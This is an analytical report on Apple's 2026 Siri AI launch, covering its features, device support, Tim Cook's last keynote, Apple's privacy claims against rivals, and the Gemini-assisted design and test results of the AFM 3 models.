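Apple kept the link to ChatGPT but did not mention it in the keynote or the three press releases. In the June beta, the user holds a finger on the text field, taps "Ask…" and chooses ChatGPT instead of Siri, according to Mendes in *Siri AI app on iOS 27 lets users easily switch*. On a Mac, Control-clicking the field gives the same choice, according to iGeeksBlog's *I tried using ChatGPT inside the new Siri AI app*.

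Neither assistant has access to the user's conversations with the other. If Titi had switched to ChatGPT after the question about dessert, he would have had to retype the dishes and Maria's cookies before asking for a menu. This is inconvenient, but it means that switching does not send Maria's message to OpenAI. Mendes found no way to make ChatGPT the permanent choice. When he closed and reopened the app during a ChatGPT conversation, it went back to Siri, though this may have been a bug.

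Siri AI no longer needs ChatGPT for general questions, so the integration now mainly serves people who prefer ChatGPT and know where to find it. OpenAI was already unhappy with the 2024 agreement, which it had expected to bring in billions of dollars in subscriptions. It complained that users had to ask for ChatGPT by name and that the answers appeared in cramped windows. Its lawyers were considering a breach-of-contract notice, according to Bloomberg reporting summarized by The Next Web.

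Other companies' chatbots had an even smaller role. Hall recalled that Apple said in 2024 it wanted to add more chatbots, such as Google's Gemini, but never did. MacRumors' *Apple Plans to Let Rival AI Chatbots Integrate With Siri* (2026) reported in March that iOS 27 would open Siri to OpenAI's competitors. The June test version contained a system for this, called Extensions, with a settings panel and an App Store section, but Apple had switched it off.

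The Next Web suggests three reasons for Apple's silence: Apple was telling European regulators that giving rival assistants access was too risky, OpenAI was threatening legal action, and a menu of competitors would have distracted from Siri AI. Apple has confirmed none of these reasons. It was also still discussing access with OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, which might be reason enough not to announce anything. The work evidently continued, because on the day Apple released iOS 27, MacRumors' *Apple's Siri AI Can Be Swapped Out for Claude, ChatGPT, Code Shows* (2026) described private code that would let Claude appear in Siri the same way ChatGPT does.

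### Pictures, writing and voices

The iPhone already had Visual Intelligence, which lets users ask about what a camera or screen shows. Apple added it to the Camera app as a "Siri mode." The user points the phone at something and taps the shutter button. A model on Private Cloud Compute then interprets the image, and Siri describes it or suggests an action. Users can photograph a restaurant bill, select what they ordered, and split the cost through Apple Cash, a payment service available only in the United States. They can also photograph a plate of food to get nutritional information. Apple gave no accuracy figures for the nutritional information, and a photograph often can't show how much oil or sugar a dish contains.

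The iPad and Mac got Visual Intelligence for the first time. iPad users can use it when they take a screenshot, and Mac users can press a keyboard shortcut, select part of the display and type a question. Apple also brought it to the Vision Pro. In the keynote's example, someone looks at a backpack and asks whether it will work as a carry-on "for my flight in September." Siri identifies the bag as an REI Flash 22 and says it should easily work for the flight to Iceland. To answer, Siri had to recognize the bag, find its size and look up the trip.

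Apple Intelligence had been able to rewrite text since 2024. Users can now also have Siri write a first draft of an email or document from a description, make specific changes, or comment on their own writing. In Mail and Messages, Siri can imitate how the user normally writes to a particular person. If someone always sends their manager short bullet points, the draft will have bullet points too. Proofreading now happens automatically as people type, in Apple's apps and most others.

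Siri's voice is also more expressive, and users can adjust its expressiveness and pace. Apple says dictation capitalizes, punctuates and formats text more accurately. Both improvements depend on a larger model that runs on the device, so many people with Siri AI won't get them.

### How much was new

Apple called Siri "completely reimagined" and "rebuilt from the ground up." Herald Business' *Biggest Siri overhaul since 2011 launch* reported that Apple called this the biggest overhaul since Siri's debut. Apple did not use that phrase in the keynote or the press releases, though its wording was at least as strong. Tom's Guide's *Apple just completely rebuilt Siri AI* also judged it the biggest overhaul since the debut, in its own words.

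Only some of Siri AI's features are entirely new. These include the app with its stored conversations, the Siri mode in the camera, and Siri's ability to write long answers from the web without ChatGPT. Reminders, music, directions and dictation are old functions that Apple says work better. Personal context, on-screen awareness and actions across apps were new to users in 2026, but Apple had announced them in 2024. Fortune (2026) described parts of Siri AI as fulfilling those earlier promises.

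The claim is more convincing as a description of how Siri works. In that respect, this was probably the biggest change since 2011, because no earlier update had replaced the old Siri's method of filling in prepared forms. It was less significant for the industry. Axios' *Apple's Siri AI is both cool and 2 years too late* (2026) noted that Apple's rivals had already moved on to agents, which can write code, search through complex file structures and handle tasks at work.

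### Devices, languages and limits

Siri AI runs on every device that already supported Apple Intelligence. That includes all the iPhones in the class action, so people who bought them for the promised Siri did not need new phones to get it. The larger on-device AI model has stricter requirements, including at least 12 gigabytes of memory on iPads and Macs.

| Product | Siri AI | Larger on-device model |
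|---|---|---|
| iPhone | 15 Pro, 15 Pro Max, and all 16 models or later | Air, 17 Pro, 17 Pro Max |
| iPad | Models with an M1 chip or later; iPad mini (A17 Pro) | M4 or later, with at least 12 GB |
| Mac | M1 or later; MacBook Neo | M3 or later, with at least 12 GB |
| Vision Pro | All models | M5 model |
| Apple Watch | Series 9 or later, Ultra 2 or later, and SE 3, with a supported iPhone nearby | None |

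The iPhone 16 Pro, which Apple had advertised with the Cafe Grenel film, therefore gets Siri AI without the new voices or the improved dictation. Phones as old as the iPhone 11 can install iOS 27, but those without Apple Intelligence, including the standard iPhone 15, keep the old Siri.

Siri AI would start in English only, while Apple Intelligence as a whole supported more than a dozen other languages. Apple added more languages on October 26. Apple also said in June that Siri AI would not be available in China, or on iPhones and iPads in the European Union, at least initially.

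Apple promised iOS 27 and the other Apple Intelligence features for the fall, with a public beta in July, but it promised Siri AI only "as a beta" and "later this year." That wording would have let Apple release iOS 27 on schedule without Siri AI, an option it had reason to want after the missed dates of 2025.

Federighi said that the new Apple Intelligence features in apps would be free, but that some, including image generation, would have daily limits because they use powerful server models. Most subscribers to iCloud+, Apple's paid storage plans, would get higher limits. Apple did not say in June what the limits would be. Cook added little on the July earnings call, where he spoke of "some kind of upgrade possibilities," as quoted in MacRumors' *2TB iCloud+ Plan to Feature Another Key Benefit With iOS 27* (2026).

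The June terms did not specifically mention a limit on Siri AI. But its longer answers and image questions also run on Apple's server models, so heavy use costs Apple money. Apple later wrote on a support page that it would introduce limits for Siri AI features in the future, depending on the complexity of the request and demand on the system. Anyone who reaches a limit will have to wait before using the feature again or pay for more access. In September, MacRumors' *Apple's Fine Print* (2026) reported that Apple had not said how much the extra access would cost.

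## Tim Cook's last WWDC keynote and Apple's criticism of its rivals

The June 8 keynote was also Cook's last as chief executive. Apple (2026) had announced in April that John Ternus, its head of hardware engineering, would succeed him on September 1. Cook would become executive chairman of the board and help with certain matters, including relations with policymakers around the world. Cook had twice opened a conference at which Apple promised Siri AI, but Ternus would be chief executive when it reached the public.

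### Cook's farewell and his successor

Cook had run Apple since 2011. By the company's figures, its market value grew in that time from about $350 billion to $4 trillion, and its yearly revenue from $108 billion to more than $416 billion. In the live part of the event, Federighi joked about his departing boss, and Cook tearfully wished the developers a last "Good morning" (The Free Press Journal, 2026). The audience gave him a long standing ovation. He told them he was "deeply grateful to have been on this journey with you," according to *Apple unveils new AI features with privacy focus at last developers conference* (Ortutay, 2026).

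The rest was a recorded video, in which Cook spoke only at the beginning and the end. He mentioned Siri briefly both times, but others presented the new products. In his closing remarks, which MacRumors' *Tim Cook Delivers Farewell Remarks at His Last Apple Keynote as CEO* (2026) called emotive, he mostly thanked developers and staff.

The Next Web's *Apple finally ships its AI do-over* (2026) quoted Cook as acknowledging, a month after the settlement, that Apple Intelligence had "not yet delivered on everything we promised." The quotation may be wrong, since it appears in neither the transcript of the video nor Ortutay's report of Cook's live remarks. The nearest thing to an apology in the video was Rockwell's remark, "we know there are times when you expect more from Siri."

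*Apple lays out its AI with a new Siri* (Davies, 2026) notes that Ternus did not appear on the main stage. A photograph in *WWDC 2026* (Snell, 2026) shows him and Cook in an audience while Federighi explains the AI strategy. Ternus is a mechanical engineer who joined Apple in 2001 and had led its hardware engineering since 2021. According to *Apple debuts Siri AI at WWDC as Tim Cook prepares to hand* (Nolan, 2026), many people took his selection as a sign that the board expects hardware and AI together to decide the next decade of competition. Apple's announcement of his selection covers his work on the Mac, AirPods and recycled aluminum but never mentions AI, so it gives little support for the AI part of that interpretation. The handover took place on September 1 as planned, and in October Cook made his first trip to China as chairman, MacRumors reported.

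### What Apple's executives said about other AI companies

Federighi began the AI part of the keynote by criticizing companies he did not name. He said some "appear to be racing forward, seemingly pursuing AI, for the sake of AI," and "without clear regard for the people" it was supposed to serve. MacRumors took him to mean OpenAI, Google and Meta, among others (*Craig Federighi Swipes at AI Rivals Who Are 'Racing Forward'*, 2026). He described Apple's alternative as building AI into products people already use, letting it draw on their data and apps, and protecting their privacy at every step.

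A few minutes later he made a more specific charge. Many AI providers talk about privacy, he said, but "by default, most of them retain your personal interactions," so users have to protect themselves by opening temporary chats, deleting conversations or switching off whole features. Federighi promised that Apple Intelligence would use people's data only to carry out their requests and that outside experts could check this. Beth Dakin, who presented Safari's new features, contrasted Apple's browser with "some browsers with AI that track your every move," according to the transcript in WWDC Index.

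Federighi and Joswiak made similar points that week on the podcast *Mostly Human*. "We don't do AI for AI's sake," one of them said. They also said Siri would not try to be anyone's friend or partner, AppleInsider (2026) reported. Federighi was more conciliatory about AI itself, calling it potentially "incredibly empowering" but saying he understood why the speed of change unsettles people, according to 9to5Mac's *Craig Federighi and Greg Joswiak talk Siri AI and more*.

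In 2024, Apple was already presenting AI as a way to make helpful products, and Snell was struck by how little its position had changed since then. Apple therefore did not invent the position to excuse its delay. But the position was convenient for a company that was two years late because it made its rivals' speed look like a fault, an irony that MacRumors pointed out.

### Who keeps the conversations

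The privacy charge is largely correct for the best-known chatbots. ChatGPT, Claude and Google's Gemini app save users' conversations by default, though all three offer a temporary chat option. The market research firm IDC (2026) also observed that ChatGPT and Claude were now collecting contextual data on their users.

"Retain" covers several practices, though, and Federighi did not distinguish between them. A company may store a conversation so the user can reopen it, let employees read it to investigate abuse, or train new models on it. Most people probably want the first and would object more to the others. Businesses that buy these services can often get stricter terms than ordinary users.

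Siri AI saves conversations too, along with the pictures taken in the camera's Siri mode, and Apple presented this as an advantage in the keynote. Someone who doesn't want a record of a question about an illness has to delete it or choose a shorter storage period, which is the kind of chore Federighi attributed to his rivals' products. At a press session after the keynote, he said of users' requests, "They're never stored. They're never accessible to anyone" (Welch, 2026, *Apple Downplays Concerns Using Google AI Models Will Undermine Privacy*). Because Siri AI saves conversations, "never stored" can only be true of the servers that process the requests. Apple's actual claim is that neither it nor anyone else can read what passes through those servers. Whether that is true depends on how Private Cloud Compute works.

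Dakin's remark is harder to check because she named no browser. A browser assistant that answers questions about a page needs the contents of that page, and many assistants send them to a server. Her accusation about recording a person's "every move" is much broader, and she offered no evidence for it. Safari's default search engine is Google, so an ordinary search in Safari still goes to a company that collects a great deal of data about its users.

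### Whether rivals' products serve people

Federighi gave no example of an AI product made without regard for people, though he could have cited the lawsuits over chatbots. Michigan Public's *Hey, Siri* (2026) noted that AI and social media companies were facing many claims of harm to minors, including mental health problems and sexually graphic or violent conversations. An assistant that does not present itself as a companion might avoid some of those harms, so the executives' remark about friendship was the most concrete part of their argument. However, lawsuits are allegations, and in June hardly anyone outside Apple had used Siri AI long enough to know how it behaved with lonely teenagers.

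The charge is weak as a description of the whole industry. Millions of people, many of them on iPhones, were using ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini for help with work and ordinary questions while Siri could not tell them what month it was. The companies behind those assistants may be racing one another, but they have also provided a service that users evidently wanted and that Apple had promised but not delivered.

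The accusation also fits some of Apple's own conduct. In 2024 it advertised a phone with AI features it had not finished, which helped its marketing more than its customers. In the same keynote where Federighi made his criticism, Apple presented a tool that makes photorealistic pictures of people from the user's photo library. Snell tried or saw several of the new image features and was skeptical of the one that changes a photo's perspective, because some faces no longer looked like the people photographed.

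Snell explained that Apple's advantage comes from making the operating system, which lets it search all the data on a person's devices without requiring them to hand that data to another company, and then send only the relevant pieces to Private Cloud Compute. IDC added that Apple's data goes back many years, whereas the chatbot makers have only begun to collect theirs. But Apple also decides how much of an iPhone other companies' assistants can access, so some of its lead in personal context comes from its control of the system, however carefully it treats the data.

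### Apple's dependence on Google

Less than two minutes after accusing unnamed companies of racing forward, Federighi announced "a deep collaboration with Google, leveraging the technologies behind their Gemini family of models." If Google was one of those companies, Apple had bought technology developed in the race he criticized.

Federighi said at the press session, "We use none of the models that Google deploys to its customers." This is consistent with what Apple had disclosed, since the two companies had made new models from Gemini technology. Subramanya said at the same session that the quality of the most powerful one was "similar" to that of Google's best Gemini models. Federighi was distinguishing the models Apple runs from the ones Google sells, but Apple still depends on Google's research.

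The arrangement need not undermine the privacy argument, because Apple runs the models itself, although some of the computers are Google's. Snell noted that Private Cloud Compute, which in 2024 meant Apple's hardware in Apple's data centers, now also included servers in Google's data centers. Apple was open about the change and took care that week to explain that it controls those servers and holds them to the same privacy specifications. The Next Web reported that the contract forbids Google to train future models on Apple users' data.

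The agreement is a bigger problem for Federighi's criticism of other companies' practices. Google has told users of its Gemini app that it may use their conversations to improve its AI. Nobody outside Google can say how much those conversations contributed to the technology Apple received. Apple's customers get privacy, but some of the model's quality may come from Google retaining other people's conversations, a practice Apple condemned on stage.

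### The first reactions

Apple's shares rose about 2 percent when trading opened that Monday, according to Nolan. *Apple WWDC* (Richmond, 2026) reported that they were up 3 percent at one point during the keynote and closed down 1.89 percent. At the $4 trillion valuation Apple had cited in April, that was a loss of roughly $75 billion. TheStreet Pro's *Apple Fails to Dazzle With Long-Awaited Siri AI Announcement* (2026) reported that the shares were still up half an hour into the keynote, which opened with general software improvements, and began to fall when the presentation turned to Apple Intelligence and Siri.

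The timing suggests that the AI announcements disappointed investors, but commentators disagreed about why. Stocktwits' *Apple WWDC 2026* (2026) blamed the lack of a launch date. Richmond thought investors had concluded that the new Siri merely matched what Google's Android already offered. Daniel Newman, head of the research firm Futurum Group, told NPR that Apple was "ticking a box, but still uninspiring" and had not given people enough reason to trust it this time. These explanations are all guesses about the motives of many traders. High expectations probably contributed too. The investor Gene Munster had called this the most important WWDC in the conference's 43 years, Morgan Stanley thought it could make Apple look like an "AI winner," and the shares were already near their record. The fall was not exceptional, though Stocktwits called it the worst in nearly three weeks.

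The press was generally kinder, though most reports mentioned the earlier failure. Bloomberg Law's *Apple’s AI Reboot Sets Stage for New Devices After Shaky Start* (2026) said the event laid the foundation for a new generation of products and presented it as Apple's case that it could overcome years of snags. Gulf News' *Tim Cook’s final WWDC sees Apple outsource key iPhone AI features* stressed Google's help. Axios judged that Apple was finally delivering what it had promised in 2024, while its rivals had moved on to building agents.

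The first half of that judgment was a little premature, since Apple had shown recorded demonstrations and opened a waitlist for developers on June 8. The second half was fair, and Federighi more or less conceded it. He told reporters that it was "very early days" for agents that carry out long tasks, but that "we're all building on agentic architectures at this point." Apple did announce one small agent, in its Passwords app, that can visit websites, sign in and replace weak passwords by itself. Snell expected more such agents from Apple, but thought the company needed "to walk before it can run." He also wanted it to release AI features throughout the year, because a yearly software cycle is too slow for the field.

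### What the delay cost Apple

On the morning of the keynote, Big Technology's *Apple's WWDC Reality* argued that Apple's failures in AI had not hurt its business at all. Apple's shares had risen 55 percent in a year. In its fiscal second quarter, iPhone revenue had set a record and made up half of Apple's $111.2 billion in total revenue. People could already use the leading chatbots on their iPhones, and no company had yet built an AI device that could replace the phone.

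The direct costs of the delay look tiny beside those figures. At that quarter's rate, Apple takes in enough revenue to cover the $250 million class action settlement in about five hours, and a year of Google's technology, at the reported price of $1 billion, in less than a day. Newman thought investors might even like that Apple was "just paying rent to Google" while other technology companies were spending enormous sums on their own AI.

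But strong sales up to June 2026 show only that customers had been willing to wait, not how many would have bought a new phone sooner if the Siri of 2024 had worked. The share price also fits poorly with the claim that AI hardly mattered. Nolan attributed its rise partly to the January agreement with Google, so investors seem to have rewarded Apple for dealing with the problem.

Unlike Big Technology, Ray Wang, an analyst at Constellation Research, distinguished between consumers and software developers. He told Axios that Apple had probably been right to put privacy and trust first for consumers, and that "if it takes them longer to get there, it doesn't matter." Developers, he said, saw how fast AI was moving elsewhere and wanted to keep up, and for them Apple had found a quicker solution than building everything itself. At its technical session for developers on the day of the keynote,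 Apple presented a new version of Xcode, its program for writing apps, with built-in support for coding agents from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google.

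## The five models behind Siri AI and what Google contributed

On the day of the keynote, Apple published an article on its machine learning research site describing the third generation of Apple Foundation Models, AFM 3, as a family of five models "custom-built in collaboration with Google." Two run on the user's device and three on servers.

| Model | Where it runs | Size | Main uses |
|---|---|---|---|
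| AFM 3 Core | All devices with Apple Intelligence | 3 billion parameters | Text and image understanding |
| AFM 3 Core Advanced | Newer devices | 20 billion parameters, 1 to 4 billion active | Siri's expressive voices, dictation |
| AFM 3 Cloud | Servers with Apple chips | Undisclosed | Most server requests |
| ADM 3 Cloud (Image) | Servers with Apple chips | Undisclosed | Making and editing images |
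| AFM 3 Cloud Pro | Nvidia chips in Google's data centers | Undisclosed | Complex reasoning, tasks that need several tools |

A program called the System Orchestrator picks the model for each request based on the request's complexity and the personal data involved, according to MacRumors' *Apple's New AI Models Contain 'None' of Google's Gemini Assistant*. Apple has not said what share of Siri's requests each model handles, which matters because Google's part in Cloud Pro is less clear than its part in the other four.

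### Fitting a model into a phone's memory

AFM 3 Core is a dense model, meaning it uses all its parameters for every token (a word or piece of a word that it reads or writes). Its 3 billion parameters would normally fill 6 GB of memory, so Apple uses quantization, which stores each parameter with fewer bits.

*Apple Intelligence Foundation Language Models Tech Report 2025* (2025) explains how Apple compressed the previous 3-billion-parameter model to 2 bits per parameter. Two bits allow only four values, and Apple used −1.5, −0.5, 0.5 and 1.5, each multiplied by a scaling factor. The compressed model needs about 0.75 GB. Such coarse rounding would ruin a finished model, so Apple simulated it during training to let the model adjust. Apple then trained a small set of additional parameters to recover some of the lost quality. Apple says it used the same kind of training to compress AFM 3, but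 it has not said how many bits it uses now.

Even when compressed, Core Advanced is too large to hold entirely in working memory, so Apple keeps the whole model in flash storage, where a phone also keeps its photos and apps, and copies only part of it into memory. At an assumed 4 bits per parameter, the model's 20 billion parameters take up 10 GB. It requires a device with 12 GB of memory, according to iDrop News' *Siri Isn’t Gemini*, but the operating system and open apps need much of that. At the same precision, 1 to 4 billion parameters take up only 0.5 to 2 GB.

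### How Core Advanced chooses its parameters

Each layer of a language model has an attention part, which relates the tokens to one another, and a feed-forward part, which processes each token separately and usually contains most of the parameters. In a common design called a mixture of experts, developers divide the feed-forward part into blocks called experts, and a small router selects a few of them for each token. This saves computation because the model doesn't use most of the experts for a given token, but it doesn't save memory because the next token may need any of them.

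A phone could fetch experts from flash as each token needs them, but that would take far too long. Suppose the phone reads 2 GB per second from flash and every token needs 1 GB of experts that are not yet in memory. The phone would spend half a second loading data for each token, or 50 seconds for a reply of 100 tokens (roughly 75 words). If it loaded that gigabyte once for the whole reply, the wait would be half a second. The read speed and the amount of data are assumptions, but whatever their values, loading the experts once would make the loading time for a 100-token reply a hundred times shorter.

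Core Advanced therefore chooses its experts for each prompt. A small dense part of the model reads the request and selects a fixed set. The device copies these "routed" experts from flash into memory and combines them with "shared" experts, which every request uses and which stay in memory. Together they form an ordinary dense model, which begins to write the reply. From time to time, the small part selects again, and the device replaces any experts that have changed.

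A high percentage of the active experts are shared, so each exchange moves little data. Reselecting experts periodically helps when a text changes topic. If someone dictates a message that begins with a recipe and ends with train times, the experts chosen for the beginning may not suit the end. *Large-Model AI for Apple Devices* describes this design as a variation on the mixture-of-experts architecture.

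Apple sets the number of active parameters, from 1 to 4 billion, in advance for each use, so it does not rise when a sentence is difficult. Apple tested the new voices and dictation with 1 billion active parameters and has not said which features use 4 billion.

### The research behind the design

*Instruction-Following Pruning for Large Language Models* (Hou, Chen and colleagues, 2025) described the underlying method a year before Apple's agreement with Google. The work was done mostly at Apple. Pruning means removing parts of a model to make it smaller and faster. Developers normally do this once, so the parts they keep have to suit every task. Hou and colleagues' method instead chooses which parts to keep based on each prompt.

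In simplified form, a feed-forward layer multiplies its input X by a table of parameters W₁, applies a function σ, and multiplies the result by a second table W₂, giving σ(XW₁)W₂. The researchers added a mask m, a list with one number for each column of W₁, which changes the output to (σ(XW₁) ⊙ m)W₂, where ⊙ means multiplying matching entries. Wherever m is zero, the corresponding column of W₁ and row of W₂ don't affect the output, so the device doesn't have to load them.

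A separate model with about 300 million parameters produces the mask by reading the prompt and scoring every column. The main model keeps a fixed number of the highest-scoring columns. The researchers trained the two models together, using errors in next-token prediction to improve both the answers and the selection of columns.

They then compared three models: an ordinary one with 3 billion parameters, a 9-billion-parameter one that used only 3 billion for each prompt, and a full 9-billion-parameter one.

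| Test | Ordinary 3 billion | 9 billion, 3 billion active | Full 9 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding, average of three tests | 34.3 | 42.0 | 44.2 |
| Mathematics (MATH) | 31.8 | 36.7 | 37.3 |
| Knowledge in many subjects (MMLU) | 61.8 | 65.5 | 67.8 |
| Open-ended requests (AlpacaEval 2.0) | 27.3 | 31.3 | 38.6 |

The method closed about nine-tenths of the gap between the small and the large model in mathematics, and more than three-quarters in coding, even though the ordinary small model had trained on almost twice as much text. On open-ended requests, which are closer to what people ask an assistant, it closed only about a third of the gap.

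It also responded faster than the full model. With a 4,000-token prompt, the first token of its reply appeared after 0.47 seconds, compared with 0.85 seconds for the full model and 0.36 for the ordinary small one. Selecting and loading the parameters took 0.11 of those 0.47 seconds. But Hou and colleagues ran these tests on graphics processors, so the loading time is a poor guide to loading from flash on an iPhone.

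Core Advanced also activates a smaller share of its parameters than the models in the paper, between a twentieth and a fifth compared with between a quarter and a half, which makes it much harder to select the right ones. Hou and colleagues selected individual columns and kept the same selection for the entire reply, whereas Apple selects whole experts and updates the selection as the reply proceeds. Hou and colleagues did something similar in training, when they cut long texts into chunks and used each chunk to select the parameters for predicting the next one.

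They also noticed that the first layers used very similar parameters for all prompts, while the parameters used in later layers varied by subject. If Core Advanced behaves the same way, that would help explain why Apple could keep so much of it permanently in memory.

### What an outside tester measured

The best independent evidence about Core Advanced comes from a developer's tests on a MacBook Pro in October. In *Exploring Apple's On-Device Model*, Simon (2026) recorded which parts of the model's files the Mac read, how much memory and power it used, and how the model answered. He did not open the files because Apple's license prohibits reverse engineering.

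The file that holds all 20 billion parameters is 4.95 GB, or about 2 bits per parameter. The model therefore needs about 5 GB of flash and 0.25 to 1 GB for the active parameters, about half as much as in the 4-bit example. Simon found that the model reselected its experts about every 32 tokens, so a 100-token reply would need about three reselections. 636 MiB of the model always stayed loaded.

Two seconds after a long request, Core Advanced and the separate safety models that screen requests together held 2.0 GiB of memory. An open model of the same class, built in the usual way, held about 15 GiB. On 20 math problems, Core Advanced used about a third as much energy as the most efficient version of an open model that Simon ran, but it had the lowest score of the four models he compared. Twenty problems are too few for a reliable ranking, but Apple's developer guide also advises against using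 the on-device model for basic math, code or logical reasoning. Simon's results support Apple's claims about memory, but Core Advanced does not replace the large server models.

### The server models

Apple says AFM 3 Cloud uses an improved version of the Parallel-Track Mixture of Experts, a design the company introduced in 2025. The design addresses a delay that affects all very large models. One chip can't run them fast enough, so engineers divide each layer among several chips, which normally have to exchange results twice per layer and often wait for each other during the exchange.

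Apple divided the model into tracks instead. Each track is a smaller model that works through several layers on its own before exchanging results with the others. In a 48-layer model, the usual method needs 96 exchanges. If the tracks exchange results only after every fourth layer, they need 12. Inside each track, every second layer has a mixture of experts. The experts in use can change with every token because the server keeps all of them in memory.

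The 2025 version also saved memory on long texts by limiting attention to a window of 4,096 tokens in three out of every four layers. In the fourth, attention covered the whole text. Apple compressed the parameters to about 3.56 bits each with a format that video games use for surface textures. Apple's graphics chips already contain circuits for decompressing this format, so decompression adds almost no computing time.

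Apple says only that it made AFM 3 Cloud's training more stable and improved the model's reasoning about and recall of the text it is given. Recall is particularly important for a question like Peterson's about her mother's flight, which the model may have to answer from several emails.

ADM 3 Cloud works differently because it makes pictures. The D stands for diffusion, as Hall explained. During training, developers add random noise to pictures, and the model learns to remove it. To make a picture, the model starts with noise and removes it in steps, guided by the user's description. Apple adds small sets of specialized parameters, called adapters, for jobs such as changing the perspective of a photo.

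Apple has disclosed nothing about the architecture of Cloud Pro except that it optimized the model for Nvidia's chips.

### What "Gemini-based" means

"Gemini" is the name of both an app and a family of models, so two MacRumors headlines that seem to contradict each other are both defensible. Charlton (2026), in *Apple Reveals New AI Architecture Built Around Google Gemini Models*, reported Apple's announcement that it had developed the models with Google "using the technologies behind the Gemini family." MacRumors later said in a headline that the models contain "none" of Google's Gemini assistant.

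When Federighi said "none" at the June 8 press session, he was talking about Google's products. He ruled out the models Google deploys to its customers, the Gemini app, its code, Google's means of deploying its models, and Google Search as the foundation for Siri's answers, as Miller reported in *Craig Federighi details Apple’s collaboration with Google for Siri AI* (2026). For current events, Siri relies on Apple's own World Knowledge Service, which Apple had been building for several years. These details describe how Siri runs, but not how much of Google's technology went into making the models.

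According to MacRumors, Subramanya said that Apple trained the four models designed to run on its own chips on proprietary data with reinforcement learning, in which a model attempts tasks and receives scores for its answers. Apple then "refined" them "using outputs from Gemini frontier models." This is distillation, in which one model (the student) is trained on the outputs of another (the teacher).

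### How distillation works

In March, The Information reported that the agreement lets Apple have the main Gemini model perform tasks and write out its reasoning, then train smaller models on the answers and reasoning (MacRumors, *Apple Can Create Smaller On-Device AI Models From Google's Gemini*, 2026). This gives the smaller models worked solutions that Apple would otherwise have to commission from people or produce with a weaker model.

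With access to the teacher's internal numbers, the student can learn more from the same text. Suppose a training text contains the sentence "Her flight lands in the afternoon." From the text alone, the student learns that "afternoon" was the right word. The teacher may give "afternoon" a probability of 50 percent, "evening" 30 percent and "kitchen" practically zero. From those probabilities, the student also learns that "evening" would have been reasonable and "kitchen" absurd.

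Apple reportedly sees all of these numbers, whereas a company that only buys answers from an AI service usually sees few or none. Gruber quoted The Information as reporting that Apple has "complete access" to the Gemini model in its own data centers. His extract cites one person with direct knowledge of the arrangement. MacTech's *Apple can now distill Gemini to customize it for Siri* (2026) quoted another passage from the report, which said that a student model can therefore learn to imitate Gemini's internal computations as well as its answers. Subramanya confirmed that Apple used Gemini's outputs but did not mention its internal computations.

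Apple had already used distillation before Google gave it a much better teacher model. For the last tenth of its 2025 on-device model's main training, Apple used a teacher it had made by enlarging an earlier version of the same model.

Simon found another trace of Google in Core Advanced's tokenizer, the component that cuts text into tokens using a fixed vocabulary. Its vocabulary has the same 262,144 entries as that of Gemma 3, a family of models that Google lets anyone download. Apple's 2025 models had a vocabulary of about 150,000, so Apple evidently switched to Google's. This makes sense for distillation, because a student model can copy its teacher's probabilities most easily if both cut the text in the same places. But the tokenizers would also match if Apple had started from parameters that Google had already trained, and Apple could have taken Gemma's tokenizer without any agreement.

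Apple wrote that all five models "shared a common initial foundation" before they specialized, but did not say what the foundation was or who made it. MacStories' *The Third Generation of Apple’s Foundation Models and AFM Core Advanced* guessed that Core Advanced was an older Apple model improved by distillation from Gemini. The date of the pruning paper fits this guess, though the tokenizer suggests Apple changed more than the last stage of training.

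### The uncertainty about Cloud Pro

Subramanya mentioned the use of Gemini's outputs only for the four models that run on Apple's chips. He related Cloud Pro to Gemini only by comparing their quality. MacRumors concluded that Google's contribution was distillation and "not a wholesale adoption of Gemini," but that goes further than what Subramanya said about Cloud Pro.

Before WWDC, press reports had described an arrangement closer to Apple adopting Google's models. According to *Apple’s Foundation Models Will Be Gemini*, Google had modified the reported 1.2-trillion-parameter model for Apple's servers, and Apple would adapt Google's models further. Cloud Pro could be derived from that model. Federighi's statement about deployed models would still be true if Google offers it to nobody else. Cloud Pro could also be an Apple design that learned from Gemini as the others did.

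Cloud Pro seems somewhat more likely to be a modified Gemini than a model distilled from it. Distilled models usually perform a little worse than the originals, and Apple says Cloud Pro is about as good as Gemini's best. Neither Apple nor Google has confirmed this.

The AFM 3 family can reasonably be called Gemini-based in the sense that Apple used Gemini to make it, but this does not mean that Siri AI passes questions to Google's chatbot. Apple based the designs of Core Advanced and AFM 3 Cloud on its own research, which it published before the agreement. Google's documented contributions are Gemini's outputs, the tokenizer that Simon identified, and computing hardware.

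Google's oldest contribution is its hardware. Apple trained AFM 3 on Google's AI chips, called TPUs, and had already used 8,192 TPUs to train its 2025 server model on 13.4 trillion tokens.

### The training data

Apple says it trained AFM 3 on public information, licensed and purchased data, open-source data, material from its own studies and synthetic data. Gemini's outputs presumably count as synthetic data. Apple also says it does not train its foundation models on users' private data or their interactions with its products.

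In October, MacRumors reported that code in a test version of tvOS, the Apple TV's operating system, suggested a new setting. It would ask users to "help improve foundation models and Siri" by letting Apple collect and use their text and audio interactions with Siri, dictation and translation. Apple would be asking permission, but if it trains on this data, its June statement about interactions will need an exception.

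### Apple's tests of the new models

Apple had its own graders compare the new models' responses with those of its earlier systems. They judged whether each response followed the instructions, was truthful and was well presented. For questions about pictures, they also judged how well the model had interpreted the image. For most of these comparisons, Apple published how often the graders preferred the new and the earlier responses. The percentages do not add up to 100, presumably because the rest were ties.

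| Comparison with Apple's earlier system | New preferred | Old preferred | Ties | New system's share without ties |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AFM 3 Core, text | 45.6% | 23.3% | 31.1% | 66% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, text | 64.7% | 8.7% | 26.6% | 88% |
| AFM 3 Cloud, images | 37.8% | 9.6% | 52.6% | 80% |
| Core Advanced, dictation | 44.7% | 17.6% | 37.7% | 72% |

For Core's understanding of images, Apple published only the share excluding ties, which was just over 61 percent. This is weaker than the text result, which was 66 percent excluding ties and 45.6 percent including them.

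The server model improved the most. Graders preferred AFM 3 Cloud's text more than seven times as often as its predecessor's. Core improved less. Its predecessor's response was as good or better on 54 percent of the prompts, so people whose devices run only Core will often notice no improvement in tasks the device handles itself.

Apple also had graders rate the voices on a five-point scale. Core Advanced scored 4.15, compared with 3.87 for the existing system. On conversational text, the scores were 4.24 and 3.82. Apple considers a difference of 0.1 highly noticeable.

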